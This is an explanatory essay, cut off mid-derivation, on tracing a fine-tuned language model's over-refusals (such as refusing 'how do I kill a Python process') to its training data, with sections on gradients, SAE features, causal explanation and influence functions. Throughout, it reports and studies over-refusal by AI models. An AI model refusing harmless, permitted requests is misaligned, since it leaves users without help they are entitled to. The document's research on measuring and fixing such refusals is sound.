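# Explaining a fine-tuned model's decision policy by its training data

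## What does it mean to ask why a fine-tuned model behaves as it does?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on pairs of prompts and responses to make such responses more likely. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to teach a specialised task, or to make a model decline harmful requests. It often has side effects. For example, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones. Researchers then try to trace the refusals back to particular training examples, which is called data attribution. The question of why a model behaves as it does usually has several true answers, and whether such a trace explains the behaviour depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

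Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small chat model (the starting model) on 200 pairs of prompts and responses. In 100 pairs, the prompt contains a violent word, as in "How do I kill my neighbour?", and the response is a refusal. The other 100 pair everyday requests, such as for a bread recipe or a polite email, with helpful answers, and none of them contains a violent word. After training, a user asks, "How do I kill a process that has frozen?", which means making the operating system stop a running program. The starting model answered this question with the command, but the fine-tuned model replies that it cannot help with violence.

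Real models do this too. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as asking how to "kill a Python process", which resembles "kill a person". In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B answered "How can I kill a Python process?" with an apology and a remark about illegal or harmful activities. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base model Olmo-3-7B, which had no such fine-tuning, did not refuse the question in any of eight attempts. These are different models, so this is not a before-and-after comparison.

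### What the training does

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix those probabilities, to make a loss smaller. For a prompt $x$ with a response of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is the negative log-probability of the response:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

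Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The first token of a refusal adds about 3.9 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.02, and about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. The sum runs over the response only, so how well the model predicts the prompt doesn't affect the loss.

In each training step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples (sometimes just one) and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each parameter. It then shifts all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. If the example is a refusal to answer "How do I kill my neighbour?", that refusal becomes slightly more probable. But the model uses the same parameters for every other prompt, so the step also changes its responses to those.

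Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, give a way to calculate the spillover. Let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing the process question minus the log-probability of answering it helpfully. Let $g$ be the gradient from the neighbour example and $\eta$ the size of the step. In simplified form, the step changes $m$ by

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot g$$

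where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ is the gradient that the process question would produce if a trainer paired it with a refusal, and $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradient if the trainer paired it with a helpful answer. So the step makes the unwanted refusal likelier whenever the neighbour gradient overlaps more with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than with $g_{\text{help}}$. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues measured just this imbalance between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes. The formula covers one small step, though, and a training run has many.

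Training a model to refuse harmful prompts can spill over to ordinary ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary prompt-response pairs and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10%.

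Many fine-tuning runs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains an adapter, a set of small extra matrices whose products are added to some of the model's weight matrices. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses LoRA with matrices of rank 4. The adapter contains everything the fine-tuning changed, so removing it restores the starting model.

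### Activations, directions and features

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. The values at a given layer and token position are the model's activations there. In Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, each list has 1,152 numbers and passes through 26 layers.

Single entries seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of entries. To find a direction for refusal, they can average the activations over prompts that call for refusal and subtract the average over harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 prompts of each kind. Adding the resulting direction to the activations while a model runs makes it refuse more often, even on harmless prompts. Earlier work had described refusal in terms of a single direction. Joad and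 colleagues computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that the cosine similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), so a single direction does not fully describe refusal.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that finds many directions at once. It turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds the original as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{\top}\mathbf{c}$. Its training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total activity in $\mathbf{c}$, so only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry, together with its direction, is an SAE feature. The SAE trained on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) has 12,288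 features, with 40 active on each token.

People or other language models then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. These labels can mislead, so a label like "violence feature" is a hypothesis about what a direction tracks. For example, one feature in that SAE responded both to requests for conspiracy stories and to the task of extracting subject lines from company emails.

Fine-tuning can cause changes that are clear in a model's SAE features but barely visible in its raw activations. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests and compared it with the original model. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the two models was 0.980 for activations and 0.707 for SAE features. This result comes from a single small model. Features also switch on and off at thresholds, so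 a slight shift in the activations can look large in the features.

### Three true answers

Why, then, does the invented model refuse to say how to kill a process?

One answer is that the model refuses prompts with violent words in them. This answer describes the model's decision policy, the mapping from situations to choices that it follows, including in situations nobody has tried. If the answer is right, the model should also refuse "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" and comply with "How do I forge my landlord's signature?", a harmful request without a violent word. A developer who knows the policy can act without changing the model, by replacing "kill" with "terminate" before the prompt goes in, or by adding prompts with violent words to a test suite. But the policy alone gives the developer no basis for predicting the result of the next round of training.

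It is possible to have good evidence about a model's policy without any evidence about where the policy came from. Röttger and colleagues, for example, inferred from the pattern of failures on their prompts that models often follow superficial rules, such as refusing when a prompt contains the word "killing". They guessed that this happened because words like "killing" had mostly appeared in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

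Another true answer is that a violence feature activates on the word "kill" and raises the probability of a refusal. This answer describes the mechanism, the internal parts and interactions that produce the behaviour when the model runs. It can be tested by intervening on the feature. If the feature is set to zero, the model should answer the process question, and if it is forced up, the model should refuse to discuss bread. Knowing the mechanism can also correct the policy answer. If the feature does not activate on "shoot a portrait", the model will probably answer, even if the rule about violent words implies a refusal.

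In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that two chat models had separate sets of features for harm and refusal. Intervening on the harm features suppressed the downstream refusal features far more than intervening on random features did. A developer could use this to switch off refusals at run time, without retraining, but doing so may also remove refusals that the model should make. When Joad and colleagues removed a refusal direction derived from safety prompts, refusals of harmless prompts fell towards zero, and so did refusals of many prompts the model should decline.

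The third answer is that the training data paired violent words with refusals and contained no harmless uses of those words. A data-level cause is a fact about the training data that, if it had been different, would have changed the trained model's behaviour. If this answer is right, training the starting model again on the same 200 pairs, plus some in which a user asks for help killing a process or shooting a portrait and gets it, should produce a model that answers the process question and still refuses the one about the neighbour. The developer can fix the dataset and use it for later models too.

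Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, ran a similar experiment. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of harmful training prompts while keeping the harmless wording, and paired the results with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on harmful prompts with refusals, mixed with either 248 of these matched harmless examples or about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. With Alpaca, the model refused 57% of the ordinary requests in one test set and, oddly, 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems. With the matched examples, it refused 21% and 1%. The quantity of harmless data therefore cannot account for the improvement, which supports an explanation based on wording. However, harmful prompts from one benchmark now succeeded 8% of the time instead of 1%, and the model still refused 59% of a set of harmless prompts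 meant to provoke refusals. In a real dataset, then, the absence of harmless uses of the same words is probably only part of the explanation.

The form of the responses in the training data can also matter. In *Think Before Refusal*, Llama-2-7B directly answered the Python question once its safety examples included a short reflection on the request before the response. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a related result for examples placed in the prompt, without training. Models refused harmless questions when the examples included an explicit statement of refusal, but not when they gave only the reasons. So the wording of the prompts, the form of the responses and the absence of harmless uses may all be data-level causes of the same refusal.

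The three answers are compatible, but none follows from the others. Two models could both refuse every prompt containing a violent word, one because a feature detects the words themselves and the other because a broader feature for danger responds to them. The same 200 pairs might also teach a different rule to a different starting model, such as one that already distinguished the two senses of "kill". Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish asking why a model produced a certain output on a certain input, the usual question in interpretability research, from asking why the model developed the behaviour at all. They regard the first question as useful but scientifically limited. A developer whose deployed model is faulty may well care more about the first question than the second.

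### Two senses of "policy"

In this literature, "policy" can mean just the mapping from inputs to outputs, or to probabilities of outputs. In this sense, two models that respond alike to every prompt have the same policy, however different they are inside. "Policy" can also mean the rule or set of weights that produces the mapping. Habibi and colleagues use this second sense when they fit a weighted sum of 75 SAE features to a model's tendency to refuse and call the result a symbolic policy.

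From here on, "policy" means the mapping. A sentence such as "refuse if there is a violent word" describes a policy, and may describe it badly. A surrogate policy is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the policy, like the weighted sum of Habibi and colleagues. The weights and features inside the language model itself are part of the mechanism. The distinction between a policy and its surrogate matters in practice because a surrogate can imitate the policy poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, Habibi and colleagues' surrogate correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 68.0% of the time. They warn against reading the surrogate as the model's complete decision boundary.

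### What is to be explained

"The model refuses to say how to kill a process" is also ambiguous. It may describe a single output. Chat systems usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so if the invented model refuses the question six times in ten, the training data may explain that rate but not why one user got a refusal and the next did not. Small changes in wording matter too. Röttger and colleagues saw minimal edits to a prompt change a response from refusal to compliance, so they put little weight on single failures.

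More often, the thing to explain is behaviour, which here means what the model is observed to do on a stated set of prompts, usually given as a rate. The rate depends on the prompts and on who or what does the counting. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), human annotators counted 38% full refusals of safe prompts and a further 21.6% partial ones. A program that searched for stock refusal phrases counted 48.4%, and GPT-4 as the judge counted 36% in total. The program also mistook an answer for a refusal because the model began by saying it was sorry to hear about the user's hamster. It is worth checking how much a refusal rate depends on the counting method before looking for the training examples behind it.

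The claim that a model refuses prompts with violent words describes a general disposition. Unlike a refusal rate, it covers prompts outside every test set, and only a claim of this kind describes the model's policy. Tests can refute such a claim more easily than they can establish it. Röttger and colleagues say of their own test suite that failure demonstrates a specific weakness, but success does not necessarily show a general strength.

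Finally, someone may want to explain the difference from the starting model. Suppose the invented starting model refused one in twenty harmless prompts with violent words, and the fine-tuned model refuses seventeen. The 200 pairs can account for the rise, but the original one in twenty comes from earlier training. In the experiments of Xue and colleagues, the starting refusal rate varied a good deal. On harmless prompts derived from the harmful training data, a Llama 3 model with its safety training stripped out refused 3.6% before fine-tuning and 100% after fine-tuning on refusals alone. Llama 2, which already had safety training, went from 22% to 95% under a variant of the method. Someone who saw only the final models might attribute all of their refusals to the new data, even though Llama 2 already refused over a fifth of these prompts before fine-tuning.

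## When does a cause in the training data count as an explanation?

The 200 training pairs, the web text that taught the starting model English, and the electricity that ran the training computer are all causes of the invented model's refusals. If any one of them had been missing, the model would not have refused to say how to kill a process. Yet only the training pairs seem to explain why it refuses. Philosophers of science have proposed several ways to tell explanatory causes from other causes, and their proposals lead to different experiments on a fine-tuned model.

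### Which causes make the difference

James Woodward's interventionism, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), connects causation to experiments. In Millière and Buckner's summary (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while all other variables in the system stay fixed.

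Let X be the number of training pairs that contain a harmless use of a violent word, and Y the probability that the trained model refuses the process question. Suppose a developer raises X from 0 to 50, retrains the starting model with the same settings, and finds that Y drops from 0.6 to 0.05. Then X is a cause of Y. Y is not a cause of X, because patching the finished model to answer the question wouldn't change the dataset.

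An explanation requires more than one such result. For Woodward, a good explanation lets people work out what would have happened under a range of other conditions. Here, those conditions could be five harmless pairs, 500 harmless pairs, or 50 extra bread recipes. Xue and colleagues tested two such conditions when they compared matched harmless examples with general ones.

It is hard to change one part of a dataset while holding everything else fixed. If the developer adds 50 pairs, training either takes more steps or passes over each old pair less often. If she replaces 50 of the everyday requests with the new pairs, the model gets less training on everyday requests. A claim about a data-level cause is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the developer changed the data to. Negative results also need careful interpretation, because deleting one refusal may change nothing if the other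 99 are enough to produce the same behavior, which is called overdetermination.

Many why-questions also contain an unstated comparison. Peter Lipton, in "Contrastive Explanation" (1990), argued that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires a cause of the first with no counterpart in the history of the second. A standard example is paresis, a late complication that only a few people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why Jones has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not, but it can't explain why Jones has paresis and another patient with untreated syphilis does not.

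The same refusal can take part in several comparisons, and the 200 pairs are the answer to only some of them:

- The model refuses the process question but answers one about bread. In the training data, refusals followed violent words and never followed words about baking.
- The fine-tuned model refuses and the starting model did not. The fine-tuning as a whole accounts for this.
- The model refuses while a second model, trained on the same pairs in a different random order, answers. The pairs cannot explain this difference, because both models had them.
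- The model declines outright instead of giving the command with a warning. Here the form of the training responses matters more than the words in the prompts.

A cause can also be too specific or too general. In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. Citing the triangle's scarlet color seems too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson as well. Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, containing enough to bring it about and little that makes no difference. Philosophers dispute whether causation itself requires proportionality, but it works well as a guide to choosing among true causes.

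In the refusal example, "the pair about killing a neighbour" is too specific an explanation if a pair about stabbing a colleague would have had the same effect. "The developer fine-tuned the model" is too general, since a model fine-tuned on recipes alone would still have answered the process question. An explanation between these two is that violent words appeared only with refusals. Attribution methods that rank single examples tend to produce overly specific explanations, and researchers can find out how much of the detail matters only by swapping examples.

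### How a behaviour works and how it arose

The causes so far have all been facts about data. The other kind of explanation describes a mechanism. In the standard account, "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Millière and Buckner apply this idea to language models. They warn that saying a model only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices, describes what it does in other words and leaves the causal structure unknown. They call this the re-description fallacy.

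A mechanistic explanation of a model's refusal would include how a harm feature drives a refusal feature, and in which layers. It would not include the training data. But training is also a mechanism, in which examples produce gradients and gradients change the model's parameters. Someone who explains a refusal by its training data is describing this mechanism, which produces the model, rather than the one that produces its answer.

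Fred Dretske drew a closely related distinction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), with learned behaviour in mind. A triggering cause starts a process at a particular moment, and a structuring cause sets up the system so that the trigger has that effect. When a general turns the ignition key and a bomb goes off, turning the key is the triggering cause and wiring the bomb to the ignition is the structuring cause. For the invented model, the user's question is the triggering cause and fine-tuning is the structuring cause.

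On Dretske's account of learning, an internal state comes to control a movement because of what the state indicates about the world. This fits gradient descent fairly well. Training strengthens the path from a feature to a refusal because the feature was active on training prompts where refusal was the right response. But the account is hard to apply to the 200 pairs, where the prompts with a violent word are exactly the harmful requests. A feature active on exactly those prompts indicates both properties equally well, so we cannot determine from the training data alone which one the model learned to respond to.

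Biologists have long separated the corresponding questions. In "Cause and Effect in Biology" (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire began its migration on 25 August. The proximate causes were shorter days and a sudden mass of cold air, which acted on the bird's physiology. The ultimate causes lay in the history of the species, in which warblers that stayed for the winter would have starved. Niko Tinbergen, in "On Aims and Methods of Ethology" (1963), distinguished four questions about a behaviour: what causes it now, what it contributes to survival, how it develops in the individual, and how it evolved.

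Tinbergen separated development from evolution, and fine-tuning is closer to development because one model changes step by step, with no population of models from which the unfit disappear. Elliott Sober illustrated the difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well. It doesn't explain why any particular child does, which depends on that child's upbringing and schooling.

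Both kinds of explanation can apply to one released model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes ten copies with different random seeds, tests them on harmful prompts, and releases the one that complies least, which also happens to refuse more harmless questions than the others. The developer's choice explains why users have an over-cautious model, while the data and random seed used in that run explain why that copy is over-cautious. Karen Neander argued against Sober that selection repeated over generations helps explain how traits arise. Her argument would apply to a developer who kept training from the chosen copy and selected again.

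### Why the levels do not reduce to one another

The starting parameters, the data, their order and the random choices during training together determine the final parameters, apart from small differences between machines. The final parameters determine the policy. But nobody knows the whole chain, and knowing one part of it is not enough to work out the next.

The 200 training pairs fit a rule about violent words and a rule about harmful requests equally well, and which rule a model learns may depend on chance as well as on the starting model. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which, near the point where an ability emerges, random variation between training runs produced clusters of models that generalised differently and had different internal mechanisms.

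Different data can also lead to the same policy. A second dataset might contain 100 harmless questions, such as "How do I kill the lights on stage?", that careless annotators refused. A model trained on it might refuse much the same prompts as the first model. The first developer should add harmless uses of violent words to the data, and the second should correct the labels, but neither could tell from the observed refusals which repair to make.

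A model's policy also does not reveal its mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how two research teams analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid. Two models could also share a mechanism at one level of detail and differ at another. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out particular tasks, which found that the high-level mechanism stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the neurons involved varied considerably.

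Similar test results are even weaker evidence, because different policies may produce them. Millière and Buckner discuss a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories about false beliefs, a standard test of whether someone understands other minds. Language models did much worse after small changes to the stories, even though the changed stories still required reasoning about a false belief.

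*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods for scoring input words, training examples and internal components share the same techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. A researcher may therefore get three sets of scores for one refusal from nearly the same mathematics. High scores for the word "kill", the neighbour example and a violence feature still measure three different things, and showing that they agree requires separate evidence.

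### The objection from identical weights

Two models with identical weights give every response with the same probability, however they were trained. One could therefore object that a model's training history is irrelevant to why it behaves as it does.

Donald Davidson gave the best-known case of this kind in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson held that Swampman's words would mean nothing, because he had never learned them through contact with the things they stand for.

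The invented model's counterpart is a model with exactly the same weights, produced by chance by a random number generator. It refuses the process question just as often and through the same features, but it was never trained on any pairs. Anyone with the weights can compute all its response probabilities, and a record of its origin would not improve the prediction.

The objection is right about policy and mechanism. The fact that the developer's 100 refusals all concerned real threats does not establish that the model refuses because it detects threats. The training history may suggest which rules to test, but the accidental model has the same policy with no history, so what the policy is must be a fact about the weights.

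The objection does not show that history explains nothing. The data affects the response through the weights, which does not stop the data from being a cause. The two models also have different explanations for why they refuse violent words rather than follow some other policy. The trained model has this policy partly because of the 200 pairs, and a different dataset would have led to different weights. The accidental model has it by luck, and there is no dataset that anyone could have changed.

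Biderman and colleagues also care about origins because an account of the training process, unlike an account of one set of weights, can apply to any model the process produces. A developer who understands how the pairs led to the refusals can predict what will happen when she trains the next starting model on them.

Davidson and Dretske would add that an internal state's history determines what the state is about, so the accidental model's "violence feature" might not represent violence. The model's policy is the same whether or not they are right.

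### Standards for mechanistic explanations

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. The explanation must concern the neural network itself and not the surrounding system, which excludes a refusal that comes from a separate safety filter. It must also refer to real entities in the model, trace a continuous causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable.

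The third condition excludes several statements about the refusal that may well be true, because they don't describe the steps by which this prompt led to this response. "Refusals are more common when the prompt contains 'kill'" gives a statistical relationship. "The model refuses in order to protect people" gives a purpose. "Models overgeneralise from small datasets" states a general law.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. A surrogate policy can be behaviourally faithful without resembling the model's internal computation. A surrogate that predicts refusals well is therefore evidence about the policy, but it doesn't establish the mechanism that produces them.

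The claim that a feature represents violence can be tested against three conditions adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the feature's activity must carry information about whether the prompt contains violence. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it impairs the model's performance. Third, it must be possible to make the model misrepresent. For example, copying the activity from a violent prompt into a request for bread should make the model more likely to treat bread as violent.

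An explanation of the refusal by training pairs does not meet the four conditions, because the pairs are not parts of the model. It is a different kind of explanation, but that does not make it a bad one, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim that only mechanistic explanations are useful. They also hold that how precise an explanation should be depends on its intended use.

For choosing between valid explanations, *Evaluating Explanations* has a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard three as the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (how well the explanation predicts data that were not available when someone devised it), and being hard to vary. They define the last with a score,

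$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if explanation $E$ is true, and $k(E)$ is a measure of the complexity of $E$. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the score.

Suppose a researcher believes that the invented model refuses prompts with violent words, and then the model answers a question about shooting a portrait. She could add an exception for photography. With complexity in bits and logarithms to base 2, an exception that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the observations more than 1,024 times as probable. If the original rule gave the surprising answer a probability of 0.05 and the amended rule gives it 0.95, one such answer is 19 times as probable under the amended rule. Two independent answers give a factor of 361, which is still too small, and three give 6,859, which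 is enough to justify the exception.

This score isn't specific to mechanisms, so it can also constrain explanations in terms of data, where it is easy to keep adding conditions until every refusal fits. However, the score depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three measures, which are the number of entities, description length and the length of the shortest program. They note that these may rank explanations differently and call the choice an open question for interpretability. They also find that current methods neglect unification, the virtue of accounting for many observations together. An explanation that traces refusals about processes, portraits and stage lights to a single gap in the training data would score well on unification.

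### Standards for explanations by training data

The word "attribution" covers two different relations between a source and an output. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports what the output says. A web page giving the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres corroborates a model's answer of 3,475 kilometres, whether or not the page was in the training data. Any model that gives the same answer has the same corroborating sources. A source is contributive if it was important in producing the output, judged by comparison with a model trained without it.

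Only contributive attribution can identify a cause in the training data. A training example whose response is "I can't help with violence" looks just like the refusal of the process question, but that resemblance is no evidence that the example produced the refusal. An example can also influence an output without resembling it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers tracing facts have found influential examples that never state the fact.

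Most methods judge the effect of removing a source by measuring the loss on the original output. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the meaning of the outputs instead. If a model trained without some document answered "3,475,000 metres", the document would not count as contributive, because the claim is the same. It would count if the model answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", which is a different claim. The choice of measure matters for refusals, since removing an example might replace one polite refusal with another. The loss on the original wording could then change a good deal even though the user still gets no help.

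Matlin and colleagues write about pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but their distinctions also apply to fine-tuning. For a measured property $f$ of the trained model, such as its refusal rate, they separate three changes to the data. Removing an example $z$ gives the difference $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$, where $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without it. Giving the example slightly more weight gives a derivative, the rate at which $f$ changes as the weight moves away from 1. Replacing one mixture of data, $w$, with another, $w'$, gives $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$. An estimate of the effect of one change does not justify a claim about the effect of another. It is a separate question whether any of these effects is for one particular training run or an average over many.

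They then list five claims that people make on the basis of attribution, with the evidence each needs:

| Claim, in the refusal example | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These pairs contributed to the refusals. | An attribution estimate for a stated property and a stated change to the data | Whether the same pairs would be useful in later training |
| They contributed because of their violent words. | Inspection of content, wording and structure, with competing explanations | Whether the model really depends on that pattern |
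| The relationship holds for new cases. | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in making them | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Adding harmless uses of the words helps. | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures side effects | Whether the reason for making the change was right, and whether it would work elsewhere |
| The pairs tied a violence feature to refusal. | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data would be best to train on next |

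A researcher doesn't have to work through the rows in order. For example, a developer can show that adding harmless uses works without knowing anything about features. The fourth row is the most likely to mislead, because a successful repair feels like proof of the diagnosis. The new pairs might have helped only because they added more examples of helpful answers. To rule that out, a researcher would need a control with the same number of ordinary pairs.

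Matlin and colleagues discuss a case from Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters to its pretraining text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents cut it by 33%, but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. This first attempt found roughly the right data, but documents were the wrong unit because their scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues worked with single tokens and suppressed the harmful ones during training, toxicity fell four- to tenfold. However, the tests on larger models reused the same tokens from the same text, and nobody yet knows whether the property behind them would hold in a new corpus.

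Biderman and colleagues set a more ambitious standard. They would judge progress towards understanding training by three abilities, each harder than the last: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, intervening when a run is heading towards a bad result, and designing training that reliably produces the desired properties. In the refusal example, a developer would first predict the refusal rate from the 200 pairs before training. She would then notice the rate climbing during a run and correct the data mix in time. Finally, she would write a dataset that produces a chosen rate.

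The last of these is still far from being achieved in comparable problems. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should depict women in each profession at the rate found in US labour statistics. Setting the share of women in the training images to that rate does not make the generator's output match it, and they know of no training method that does.

They also insist that these abilities are necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. Someone could predict refusal rates by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good dataset by trying thousands of mixtures, without being able to say why the curve or the dataset works. This is also a useful check on Woodward's approach, since answering many what-if questions about refusal rates counts for more when the answers follow from a few facts about the data than when they come from a long table of past results.

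These standards only partly cover the needs of the people who would use attribution. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning, none of whom had heard of training data attribution, and then surveyed 31 model developers. The developers used a mock debugging tool to try to find the cause of a model's error, once for bird photographs and once for credit scores. The tool could show which training examples would matter most if they were removed, relabelled or given more weight.

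Developers were split between the settings, choosing removal 38% of the time, more weight 39% and relabelling 23%. According to their written answers, the choice depended on what they already suspected. Those who thought the training images lacked variety wanted to add data, while those who suspected wrong labels wanted to change them. In 64% of choices, developers asked to see ten training examples, the most the tool allowed, and nobody asked for just one. They also wanted reliable scores and a repair that would leave the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

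The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and the tasks involved no language models. Still, the finding fits the refusal example. The most common attribution in the survey was to missing data, but most methods can only score examples that are present. The developer forgot to include a harmless question about killing a process, so no ranking of the 200 pairs will contain it.

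### Tests for a data-level explanation

1. Is the comparison explicit? A refusal needs an alternative, such as a direct answer, the starting model's response or the response to another prompt.
2. Is the change to the data explicit, including what replaces anything removed, and what stays fixed?
3. Does retraining with that change alter the behaviour as predicted, while a control change of the same size does not?
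4. Is the cause at the right level of detail? Swapping in other examples that share the supposed cause should preserve the behaviour, and swapping in similar examples without it should not.
5. Does the explanation correctly predict responses to prompts that played no part in finding it?
6. If the claim also concerns a mechanism or a policy, is there separate evidence for that part?
7. Does the result hold across random seeds and starting models, or does the claim cover only one run?
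8. What happened to the rest of the model's behaviour, including the refusals it ought to keep?

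## What exactly is claimed when an example is said to have influenced a behaviour?

Suppose an attribution method gives the pair about killing a neighbour the highest score of the 200 training pairs. The score estimates the result of an experiment that nobody ran, in which someone changes the data, trains again and compares the new model with the old one. Attribution methods differ in which experiment they consider, and most estimate its result roughly. Two methods can therefore rank the same pairs quite differently even when both work as designed.

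### The experiment behind a score

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, split the experiment into a property of the model, a change to the data and a training process. If $f$ is the property, $\theta$ the parameters of the actual model and $\theta'_z$ the parameters after a change to example $z$, the influence of $z$ is

$$I(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta'_z) - f(\theta)\right]$$

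where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in training or measurement.

Most methods use gradients, so they need a measure of behaviour that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. A refusal rate counted from a few hundred answers does not vary smoothly. Researchers usually substitute the loss on one recorded response, even though that loss can change while the model still refuses. The log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of answering is closer to what the developer wants to know.

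The effect depends just as much on how the data is changed. Deleting the neighbour pair might have a noticeable effect, while replacing it with a refusal to help stab a colleague might have almost none.

The developer could repeat the original training run without the pair, keeping the same random seed and data order, or she could repeat it many times with different seeds and orders and average the effect. Suppose deleting the neighbour pair lowers the refusal rate from 0.60 to 0.45 in the run she released, but by only 0.01 on average over 20 other runs. The pair then had a large effect on her model, but it has little effect on the models this dataset tends to produce. Biderman and colleagues note that data seen later in training has a larger effect, so a pair's position matters in a single run, while averaging over reshuffled runs evens out the effect of position. They add that researchers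 often confuse the two settings.

### From deletion to a derivative

With 200 pairs, a developer could delete each one in turn and retrain the model every time. With millions of examples this is impractical, and the usual shortcut is the influence function. Frank Hampel introduced it in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation.

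Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, and suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)$$

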